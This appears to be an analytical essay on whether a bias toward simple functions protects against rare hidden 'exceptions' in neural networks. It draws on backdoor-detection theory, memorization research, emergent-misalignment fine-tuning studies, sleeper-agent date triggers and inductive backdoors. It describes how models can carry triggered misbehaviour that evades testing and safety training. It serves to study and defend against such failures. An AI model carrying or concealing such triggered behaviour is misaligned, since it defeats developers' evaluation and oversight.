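A prior with a very heavy tail can still lead to good predictions. Suppose the target function takes 20 bits to describe and the prior is flat over complexity from 0 to 128 bits. The target then has a prior probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. Nearly all of the remaining probability is on functions that are unrelated to the target and get about half of the answers wrong. The chance that such a function matches 64 training labels is about 2⁻⁶⁴, or 5 × 10⁻²⁰. After training, the target is therefore more than 100 billion times as probable as all of these unrelated functions together.

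Mingard and colleagues tested this account on their seven-bit networks. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total probability measured in the random networks by an estimate of the chance that a function at that level fits the training data. They estimated this chance by averaging (1 − ε)ᵐ over the five functions at that level with the fewest errors. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that training found, across targets of different complexity and training sets of different sizes. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. As the training set grew, the chance of fitting it peaked more sharply around the complexity of the target.

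The strength of the prior still mattered when most of the answers were known. In one test, the training set contained 100 of the 128 strings. In 10,000 samples, networks with a spread of 1 found no solutions with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70, and networks with a spread of 8 found none below about 70.

The formula for survival contains a function's error rate but not its complexity. Data remove complex functions because most complex functions are wrong on many common inputs. A function that is wrong only where data are scarce has a good chance of surviving, however complex it is:

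| Where the function is wrong | Chance of surviving a million examples | Chance of surviving a billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 |
| 1 input in 100,000 | 0.005% | Effectively 0 |
| 1 input in a million | 37% | Effectively 0 |
| 1 input in 100 million | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 input in 10 billion | 99.99% | 90% |
| Only inputs that training can't produce | 100% | 100% |

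The seven-bit experiments provide little evidence about the lower rows, because all 128 strings were equally common. With 64 of them in the training set, a function that is wrong on one string fits the training set half of the time. A function wrong on five strings fits about 3% of the time, and one wrong on 64 strings fits about one in 2 × 10³⁷ training sets.

Even here, the difference between individual functions and totals matters. There are 128 functions that differ from the target on exactly one string. If singling out a string adds seven bits to the description, each of them is 128 times less probable than the target in the prior, but together they are as probable as the target. The data then remove about half of them. So the posterior would favour the target strongly over each particular flawed function, and only by two to one over all 128 of them combined. (Any further bits needed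 to say that there is an exception would improve these odds.)

In the chatbot example, the exception covers 8,192 of the possible inputs, and a training set of a million requests has a 99.3% chance of containing none of them. The plain filter and the exception filter are two of 2⁸¹⁹² functions that give the same answers outside the exception, one for each possible combination of answers inside it. Most of these functions take more than 8,000 bits to describe, but all of them fit the data perfectly if no training example falls in the exception. The same data would easily rule out functions of only a few hundred bits that are wrong on common requests.

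## What an exception for a rare input costs

When no training example triggers the exception, only the prior can favour the plain filter over the exception filter. How strongly it does so depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe the exception. Two premises of the argument from simplicity depend on that number: that rare misbehaviour makes a function more complex, and that such functions therefore get negligible probability.

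### The posterior odds of one exception

Let f be a simple function that is right on every training example, and let g be a function that equals f except on a set of inputs A. A fresh input falls in A with probability p, and describing A and what g does there takes c extra bits. Under the idealized simplicity prior, g starts out 2⁻ᶜ times as probable as f. It then fits m independent training examples only if all of them miss A, which has a chance of (1 − p)ᵐ. Averaged over possible training sets, the posterior odds of g against f are therefore

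2⁻ᶜ × (1 − p)ᵐ ≈ 2⁻ᶜ × exp(−pm).

(For any one training set, the odds are 0 if an example fell in A and 2⁻ᶜ if none did.)

With a billion examples and a p of one in a million, the data multiply the odds by e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which rules out g however short its description is. If p is one in 10 billion, the factor is 0.90, which has the same effect as about a seventh of a bit of extra description, so the odds depend almost entirely on c.

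Suppose we write the exception filter in an invented programming language that uses 7 bits for the instruction "give the opposite answer when the next k features match this pattern", 6 bits for the value of k, and 27 bits for the pattern. Then c = 40, and the plain filter is about a trillion times as probable as the exception filter. The million training requests change that ratio by less than 1%. Both premises seem to hold for this one exception.

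The calculation assumes that the shortest description of g is a description of f plus the extra c bits. The shortest description of g can't be much longer than that, but it can be shorter. For example, suppose the designers want the chatbot to refuse requests about weapons unless they come from a museum. The function they want now has an exception, so a function that also refuses museums is simpler. A simplicity prior would favour this flawed function, and if requests from museums are rare enough, the data wouldn't correct it.

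### One given exception and any exception at all

The network is about a million times less likely to compute f with a particular exception that takes 20 bits to describe than to compute f without exceptions. But there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) different 20-bit descriptions. If each describes a different exception, the network is about as likely to have one of these exceptions as to have none.

The exception filter has a lot of company too. There are 2²⁷ possible patterns of 27 features, and each gives an exception that costs 40 bits, so their combined odds against the plain filter are

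2²⁷ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻¹³ = 1/8,192.

Each feature added to an exception's pattern halves the probability of any one exception but doubles the number of possible exceptions, so their combined probability stays the same. Before training, exceptions that affect two inputs in a trillion are therefore as likely, taken together, as exceptions that affect half of all requests.

Training removes the exceptions with short patterns, because these affect common requests. Adding up all the lengths from 1 to 39, and weighting each by its chance of surviving the data, gives combined odds of about 1 in 440 after a million examples. After a billion examples, they are about 1 in 930. A thousand times as much data only halves the odds, because it removes about ten more pattern lengths and leaves nine. (The exceptions that remain are much rarer, so the data are still doing something useful.)

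These figures depend heavily on the instruction taking 7 bits. If it took 2 bits, the odds after a million examples would be about 1 in 14, and if it took 20 bits, they would be about 1 in 3.6 million. No theorem gives the number of bits for a real network.

After a million examples, a new request from the training distribution has only about a 2 in 10 billion chance of falling in an exception of this form, so the combined odds hardly matter for a random request. The combined odds become important if someone is searching for an exception, or if a change in what users send could make a rare pattern common. So the premise that the probability is negligible is plausible for any given exception and for a random input, but it doesn't follow that the combined probability of all the exceptions is negligible.

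The combined odds, summed over exceptions of all lengths, would be infinite if there were 2ᶜ exceptions of c bits for every c. A self-delimiting code prevents this. In such a code, as in the Occam bound, no description is the beginning of another, so the sum of 2⁻ᶜ over all descriptions is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality).

Marking where a description ends takes extra bits. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives an upper limit of log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n bits for a number n, up to a constant. A number near a million can then take almost 30 bits instead of 20. Under such a code, all the strings of length L together get a probability of about 1/L², up to a constant factor. That is 1 in 400 for the million or so strings of 20 bits, and about 5% for all strings of 20 bits or more. Even strings of at least 1,000 bits have a total probability of about 0.1%, though each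 has a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The self-delimiting code therefore makes the total probability finite, but not necessarily small. The same slow decline leaves so much probability on complex functions in general.

### Cheap exceptions

Some exceptions take far fewer bits than others that are equally rare. If all 27 features in the pattern have to be "yes", the program doesn't need to list them, and the whole exception might take 15 bits instead of 40. It would be about 33 million times as probable as an exception for a typical pattern, although both patterns turn up once in 134 million requests.

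A condition based on a date, for example, takes few bits to specify. Choosing a year within a given century takes less than 7 bits, while choosing a password of 20 random letters takes 94. The instruction that follows the condition takes the same number of bits in both cases, so the exception "from 2027 on" is about 10²⁶ times as probable as an exception for one particular password. It also does much more damage, because it affects every request from the start of 2027.

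If all the training data come from before 2027, the date exception has p = 0, and no amount of such data makes it less probable. The same is true of other conditions that are easy to describe and absent from the training set, such as a new language or an unusually long text. The simplicity prior therefore gives good protection against arbitrary exceptions, such as a random password, and much less against exceptions that coincide with a simple change in the inputs. (The network has to be able to detect the condition, so a date exception requires something in the input that indicates the date.)

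### The same cost in Solomonoff prediction

Hutter's paper contains an exact counterpart of this calculation for Solomonoff prediction, the idealized method that weights every program by its length. Suppose the method has seen n ones in a row, for example n days on which the sun rose. The probability it gives to a zero next is

M(0 | 1ⁿ) ≈ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾,

where K(n) is the complexity of the number n, and "≈" means equal up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on n.

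One half of the proof works by constructing exceptions. Any program that prints the ones seen so far can be given an extra instruction that stops it at the right point and prints a zero. The addition contains a description of n, which takes K(n) bits, and a fixed amount of code. Each altered program is therefore about K(n) bits longer than the original, and together the altered programs have about 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾ times the probability of the originals.

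The other half shows that the probability can't be much higher. A string of n ones followed by a zero can't be the beginning of another such string, so the probabilities of these strings for all n add up to at most 1. If a program can approximate such a list of probabilities from below, the list gives n at most a constant times 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾, because a code based on those probabilities can't make the description of n much shorter than the shortest program for n.

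Laplace's rule, a classical formula for the same problem, puts the probability of a change at 1/(n + 2), which falls smoothly as n grows. Laplace believed that the sun had risen 1,826,213 times, so his rule gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it fails to rise tomorrow. Solomonoff prediction gives a probability of at most about 1/n for most n, but the probability rises sharply whenever n has a short description. A typical number near a million has a complexity of at least about 20 bits, while 2²⁰ needs only a description of 20 and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. If these take 10 bits, the predicted chance of a change is about a thousand times higher on day 2²⁰ than on an ordinary day nearby.

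Hutter admits that this looks odd but doesn't find it absurd, because things do sometimes happen at simple numbers, such as the software failures people expected on 1 January 2000. The sum of these probabilities over all n is also finite, which limits how strongly and how often the method can predict surprises. But a finite sum can still be worryingly large, as with the combined odds of exceptions. The constants depend on the programming language and the theorem doesn't give their size, so only large differences in probability between values of n mean much.

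### Whether networks have the same costs

These are all lengths of code in a programming language, and the probability that a network has an exception doesn't necessarily track them. A symmetry argument shows how large the mismatch can be.

Suppose a fully connected network receives the 40 features as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and its weights are drawn independently from one distribution that is symmetric around zero. If a setting of the weights produces an exception that requires "yes" on some feature, reversing the sign of every weight attached to that feature produces an exception that requires "no" instead. Both settings are equally probable and give the same plain rule. All 2²⁷ patterns are therefore exactly equally probable, so the pattern in which every feature is "yes" no longer has a 25-bit advantage.

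The same argument applies to swapping features, so an exception can use any 27 of the 39 features outside the plain rule. That makes about 5 × 10¹⁷ equally probable exceptions. Their total probability is at most 1, so each has a probability of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ before training. Any one exception is therefore very unlikely, but this bound doesn't rule out a high total probability.

In a large language model, by contrast, a date exception might be easier to add than its description length suggests. A program would need a lot of code to work out that a text dates from 2027, but a model that already represents this internally might need only a few changed connections to behave differently in response.

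The bound that Dingle and colleagues proved for input–output maps gives only upper limits on the two probabilities, so it doesn't determine their ratio. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) suggests that description length is the wrong quantity for exceptions that an attacker plants through training data. In its framework, vulnerability to these exceptions depends on "memorization capacity", which is determined by the possible inputs, their distribution, the class of functions and the changes the attacker may make to an input.

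The formula 2⁻ᶜ is therefore a rough guide at best. The distinction between one exception and all of them still holds despite the objection, since it only requires a great many exceptions. The claim that conditions such as dates are the simplest is less secure, because it depends on what the particular network can easily represent.

### Recognizing an exception when its input arrives

A developer who can't rule out exceptions in advance might still recognize one when its input arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility for backdoors, which are exceptions that somebody has planted. It uses a game between an attacker and a defender, played with a fixed class of yes/no functions.

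1. The attacker chooses a distribution over inputs and an original function from the class.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects one input, the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, and the inputs on which the two differ may have a total probability of at most ε.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a fresh random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to work out which.

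The defender can read the complete description of the function and test it on more inputs from the distribution.

The game gives the defender a specific input because searching a whole network for exceptions can be infeasible. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Goldwasser and others, who planted backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of the network alone can detect. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers a different kind of trigger, a small patch of pixels that forces a chosen answer whatever the rest of the picture contains. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a trigger is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

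The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. Nothing would then distinguish the original from the backdoored version. Attackers must also choose the original function before they learn the trigger. Otherwise, they could choose an original that already had an exception there and "plant" a backdoor by removing it. The backdoored function would then be the simpler of the two, like the filter that refuses museums.

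With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the VC dimension d of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning lies between

max(½, 1 − 15dε) and max(½, 1 − ½(d − 1)ε).

For an exception as rare as the one in the filter, ε is 1 in 134 million. If d is a million, the defender can win between 88.8% and 99.6% of the time. If d is a billion, some attacker can hold the defender to 50%, which is no better than guessing. That attacker finds a set of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and labels them at random, so changing one label gives a function that looks just as normal as the original.

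The defender tests the suspect function by relearning it. The defender labels a fresh sample of inputs with the function, uses them to predict the answer on the given input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor. The samples have to be small enough that most of them miss the exception. For the filter, a sample would contain about 27 million requests, and at most a fifth of the samples would include a request from the exception.

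Christiano and colleagues also analyse a strategy that works almost as well and is closer to the argument from simplicity. The defender draws a replacement function h with a probability proportional to

P(h) × exp(−m × disagreement),

where P is a prior, m is a number the defender chooses, and the disagreement is the probability that h and the suspect function differ on a random input. This is the same trade-off as in the posterior odds. Suppose the suspect is the exception filter, the prior is the simplicity prior with c = 40, and m is 134 million. The plain filter is then about 400 billion times as likely a replacement as the exception filter itself. The defender would compare the two answers on the trigger and notice the difference. So a simplicity prior can be useful for recognizing an exception even when it can't guarantee that there isn't one.

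According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension d is similar to its number of parameters. If the training set grows in proportion to the parameters, ordinary training should remove exceptions whose frequency ε is well above 1/d, because they would show up often in the data. The exceptions that survive are roughly those a defender could detect in principle.

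In practice, the defender has limited time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists too. Sometimes defence is easier than learning. For decision trees, which check features one at a time to reach an answer, and for uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only has to count the features the tree checks. Written as a tree, the exception filter checks 28 features for a request in the exception and about three for a typical request. An alarm that goes off after 15 checks would catch the exception and wrongly flag about one ordinary request in 16,000.

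This defence examines how the function computes its answer, so someone can disguise the exception by rearranging the computation. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula that makes an exception for a single input, but no individual step looks unusual when the formula is evaluated on that input.

If two cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker can change the circuit's answer on a single input and scramble the circuit so thoroughly that any efficient defender does barely better than guessing. The change has a short description, roughly the trigger and an instruction to reverse the answer, so an exception can be simple to describe and still hard to find.

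Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce anything like this construction. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason for a related case, in which the attacker can influence training only through the labels of the examples. If training can install the condition that sets off the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover that condition by running the same training procedure. But this defence needs representative examples of the trigger, and nobody has those for an accidental exception that has never been encountered.

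The main limit on what the game implies for trained networks is that its trigger is random. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) contrasts this setup with a model in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker picks the inputs, and finds that neither is simply harder for the defender. In ordinary training, the exception comes from the architecture and the data, without an attacker to plant it or a random draw to select the trigger. Christiano and colleagues point out that relearning is then an unsatisfying defence, because a similar learning process produced the exception.

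The date exception has both problems. The trigger in the game comes from the same distribution as the defender's samples, so a request from 2027 can't be the trigger if all the samples are older. And if a network's architecture makes the date exception easy to implement, the relearned copies may have it too. They would then agree with the suspect network on the first request of 2027, and the defender would accept the answer.

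## Exceptions in trained networks

The figure of 40 bits for the exception filter applies only to an invented programming language, but experiments on trained networks give a rough idea of how hard exceptions are for them to learn. Researchers have studied how readily networks learn the exceptions in their training data, and whether a network that learns a bad behaviour in one narrow setting confines it to that setting.

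### Why accurate networks memorize rare examples

An image classifier often reproduces the given labels for at least 95% of its training pictures, including mislabelled ones, but correctly labels only 50–80% of new pictures. It must have memorized many training labels that it couldn't have inferred from the other pictures. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason why the most accurate learner would do this.

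Feldman treats each category as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, and a learner may not be able to predict well on one until it has seen an example from it. Among n training examples, some will be the only one from their subpopulation. If that subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, memorizing the example lowers the overall error by about 1/n, but memorizing an outlier gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the learner has to memorize both.

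Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of input with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and each one that the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. A learner that guessed the labels of these examples from ten categories would get nine-tenths of them wrong, so its error would rise by about

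0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07.

That is 7 percentage points, in a setting where the best possible error is about 15%. A simplicity bias strong enough to reject one-off exceptions would therefore make a network considerably less accurate, and engineers who tune networks for accuracy will tend to weaken it.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real pictures. They gave each training example a memorization score:

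(chance of a correct answer after training with the example) − (chance of a correct answer after training without it).

To estimate the scores, they trained 4,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and 2,000 on random subsets of ImageNet, a much larger collection. Each subset contained 70% of the training pictures. About 32% of the ImageNet pictures scored 0.3 or more. Removing those pictures from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random.

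Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorized training picture made a large difference to the answer on one test picture. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test pictures, 774 of which depended strongly on only one training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test pictures from 72.1% to 45.4%, which explained nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Some of the strongest effects came from near-duplicates, such as photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the effects were weaker and mostly involved pictures that merely looked alike. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs among handwritten digits, which vary much less.

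Memorizing a training example helps because it also changes the network's answers on similar inputs. For the same reason, it can do harm when the label is wrong. If the only training photograph of a stop sign with a wasps' nest is labeled "speed limit", the network will probably learn that label and misread other signs like it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorization can make a model worse when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help with inputs that combine several rare features.

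### How much room language models have

Language models have a lot of room for exceptions. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which contain no patterns to generalize from, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their largest models had 1.5 billion parameters, which gives

1.5 billion × 3.6 = 5.4 billion bits,

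or enough for 135 million exceptions at 40 bits each. On real text, the models memorized until this capacity was full and then began to rely more on general patterns.

A model with enough capacity to store an exception may still fail to learn it. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of how well language models handle rare words, found that models scored much lower on rare words than on frequent ones. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words improved performance on rare words even when the models stayed the same size.

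In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) investigated why larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones miss. They started with a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks, each made up of features of differing importance. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance.

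Suppose one task makes up 99.75% of the data and another makes up 0.25%, and the j-th feature of each has an importance of 1/j². The rare task's most important feature then has a utility of 0.0025. The common task's 19th feature has a utility of 0.9975/361 ≈ 0.0028, and its 20th has 0.9975/400 ≈ 0.0025, slightly less than the rare feature's. A network would therefore need a width of at least 20 to learn the rare task's main feature, and a narrower one would learn nothing about that task, however much data it had.

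Network size also affects whether a network retains what it learns from rare examples. A small network learns something from each batch of rare examples, but the common examples that follow overwrite it before the next rare batch arrives. Once a large network has learned the common tasks well, further examples of them hardly change its weights, so what it learns about the rare task can accumulate.

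Huang and colleagues checked this in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary training text, at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and also did well on unseen examples. The models learned less when the same total number of examples arrived in larger, less frequent groups.

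Exceptions therefore seem to become easier to learn as models grow. A developer who finds that a small model didn't learn a rare pattern can't assume that a larger model won't learn it either. However, the inserted tasks had consistent rules and thousands of training examples, so they were easier to learn than a one-off exception. The experiments also didn't cover extreme frequencies or the largest language models.

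### Removing what a network has memorized

Measuring an exception by the extra bits it needs assumes that the flawed function is built from the good one plus an addition. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that networks are organized roughly this way. They split a network's weights into components and ranked them by curvature, which measures how sharply the average loss changes when a component changes. Curvature is high for components that many inputs rely on and low, on average, for those that serve only a few. They deleted the low-curvature components.

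In one test, researchers trained an image model on pictures, 10% of which had random labels, and then edited the model. Before the edit, the model gave the random label for 81.6% of the randomly labeled pictures and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. So the model could still apply the general rule to most of the pictures for which it had learned an exception.

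They made a similar edit to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

| Task | Performance after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit barely reduced accuracy on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. In principle, the same edit might remove a dangerous exception that ordinary text never triggers, because the components that produce it would have low average curvature. But it would remove many rare facts along with it.

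The exceptions in these experiments were all in the training data, either as pictures with odd labels or as facts in the text. The results show that networks will learn an exception, despite the added complexity, if it lowers their training loss. An exception that no training example requires doesn't lower the loss, so these results provide little evidence about how often a network would acquire one.

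### Narrow training with broad effects

Another way to measure how strongly training favours simple rules over exceptions is to train a model to behave badly on one subject and test whether it behaves badly on others. Behaving badly everywhere fits the new training data as well as behaving badly on that subject alone, and it is a simpler rule because it doesn't require an exception to the model's usual good behaviour.

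Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialized data set.) The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about other subjects, such as recommending illegal acts and claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned (clearly contrary to what its developers wanted), compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

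Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected. The paper's own data sets consisted of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that models trained on them gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

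Betley and colleagues used several controls to narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The harmful content alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the researchers suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. The effect also appeared in a base model, which had only learned to predict text and had no safety training to lose.

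Forgetting may still explain part of the effect in other experiments. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers contain no bad behaviour to generalize from, so some of the misalignment probably comes from the model losing the effects of earlier safety training.

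### The cost of the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, compared the broad solution with a narrow one. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the model misaligned in general. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they added a KL divergence penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

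They then compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how well a solution fits the training data for a given norm, which is the overall size of the change to the model. (If one weight changes by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.) Stability is how well the solution keeps its fit with random noise added to it. The general solution did better on both. Once the researchers removed the penalty, further training moved the narrow model back towards general misalignment.

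This is some of the most direct evidence that confining bad behaviour makes a function more complex. The narrow model needed a larger change to fit the same data, presumably because it had to distinguish medical questions from all the others. The simpler function behaved badly everywhere, so the simplicity bias spread the bad behaviour from a subject that the fine-tuning data covered to others that it didn't.

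For example, suppose the company continues training the plain chatbot filter only on 1,000 chemistry requests, all wrongly labelled. Reversing every answer takes one instruction, and reversing only the chemistry answers also needs a condition, which might add 10 bits to the description. Under the simplicity prior, the filter that is wrong about everything would then be about a thousand times as probable as the one that is wrong only about chemistry. A single correctly labelled request on another subject would rule out the complete reversal. The penalty in the medical experiment supplied this kind of evidence.

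How much a model must change to learn the general solution depends on what it has already learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. The adapter adds the product of one column of numbers and one row to a weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, it has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. Such a small change is probably enough because the model already represents much of the bad behaviour from human writing. The norm of a change is not its description length, so comparing norms doesn't show how many bits a solution takes to describe.

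Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate (the size of the training steps) changed over time. They looked for a run that had learned the training data at least as well as another but behaved better on other questions. The differences they found shrank as they sampled more answers, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise. But changing the learning rate is a fairly weak way to search for alternatives, and the researchers acknowledge that all the runs may have ended at the same solution.

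Some details of emergent misalignment are less certain than the basic effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on risky financial advice. Further training on as few as 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model from a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites evidence that the measured rates change substantially when a different model judges the same answers, or when researchers move the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. It describes the reason for the broad generalization as still contested.

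Some critics also object to the word "broadly". They argue that the bad behaviour spreads strongly between topics only when the task stays much the same, such as giving advice, and that it spreads weakly from code to conversation. If they are right, the networks are biased against carrying the behaviour from one kind of task to another, as well as against confining it to a narrow subject. Simplicity would then favour a boundary somewhere between the exact training subject and all possible inputs, and nobody can yet predict where.

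### Behaviour tied to a trigger

A model can also learn to misbehave only under a particular condition, if its training data include examples with and without that condition. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt and well otherwise. One trigger was the stated year, much like the date exception in the chatbot example. The triggered behaviour survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

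A bias towards simple functions when a network first learns a task doesn't guarantee that later training will remove an exception the new data no longer requires. Gradient descent starts from the current weights and changes them only where that lowers the loss. If the trigger never appears in the safety training, the triggered behaviour doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent has little tendency to remove it.

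Later results on persistence are mixed. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) used a more complicated trigger, news headlines about events after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the triggered behaviour fairly well, but it worked poorly on simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

One conjecture is that the parts of a network that detect a simple trigger are almost inactive without it, so training on ordinary inputs barely changes them. Detecting a complicated trigger would take more computation on every input, so ordinary training could disturb the parts that do it. A vague condition may also sometimes set off the bad behaviour on ordinary inputs, where training corrects it. On either account, the bad behaviour would be hardest to train away when its trigger is easiest for the network to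 detect. The length of a condition in English is a poor guide to how easily a network can detect it. For example, "the headline is from after the training data ended" is short but may be hard for a small model to check.

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned, but only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word. A developer who tested the model without the trigger would see a well-behaved model.

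In these experiments, researchers deliberately put the condition into the training data. The results show that large models can retain such exceptions for a long time, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

### Conditions that nobody put in the data

Some evidence suggests that models also learn conditions that researchers did not intend. When Betley and colleagues asked their insecure-code models to write their answers to ordinary questions as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose in every model, including those that had seemed unaffected when they answered in plain text. Another version of GPT-4o, trained only on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, was most misaligned when the questions had a format similar to its training data.

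The fine-tuning data never contrasted formats, so the models had no examples showing that format should matter. The bad behaviour spread more to inputs that resembled the training data than to those that didn't. For the developer, the result is still an exception, because a model could pass every test in plain text and misbehave when asked to answer in code.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Betley and several co-authors, reports that fine-tuning a model to use outdated names for birds made it answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by describing the telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that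 film's Terminator. The training data contained no examples of those goals or of the Terminator's behaviour in 1984.

The second experiment is especially hard to reconcile with the premise that rare misbehaviour makes a function more complex. For a model that knows the films, "act as this character would in the stated year" is a short rule that already includes the exception for 1984. Staying benevolent in every year may well take extra bits, as making an exception for museums did in the filter example. The researchers chose the training examples to fit the character, so the experiment shows that such a case is possible but not that it is common.

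Inspecting the training data may not reveal the risk either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with known negative associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a reader could not recognize any bad behaviour in them.

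The unintended conditions in these experiments involve things the model already represents, such as a format or a year with a meaning in fiction. None of them resembles the exception filter's arbitrary pattern of 27 features, which is consistent with the expectation that exceptions that add little complexity are the most likely to arise. But the researchers found these conditions because they had some idea of where to look, which nobody would have for an arbitrary pattern.

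## Error bounds that survive a change of distribution

With a guarantee that covered unfamiliar inputs, developers would not have to guess where a network's exceptions are. Bounds based on independent examples apply only to the training distribution. A bound on Solomonoff prediction (also called Solomonoff induction) extends beyond it, and is probably the strongest theoretical support for the argument from simplicity to trust.

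### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff prediction is Bayesian prediction over all programs, where a program of l bits starts with weight 2⁻ˡ. Here each program assigns probabilities to the possible answers to an input, and the predictor takes the weighted average of those probabilities. After receiving the correct answer, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

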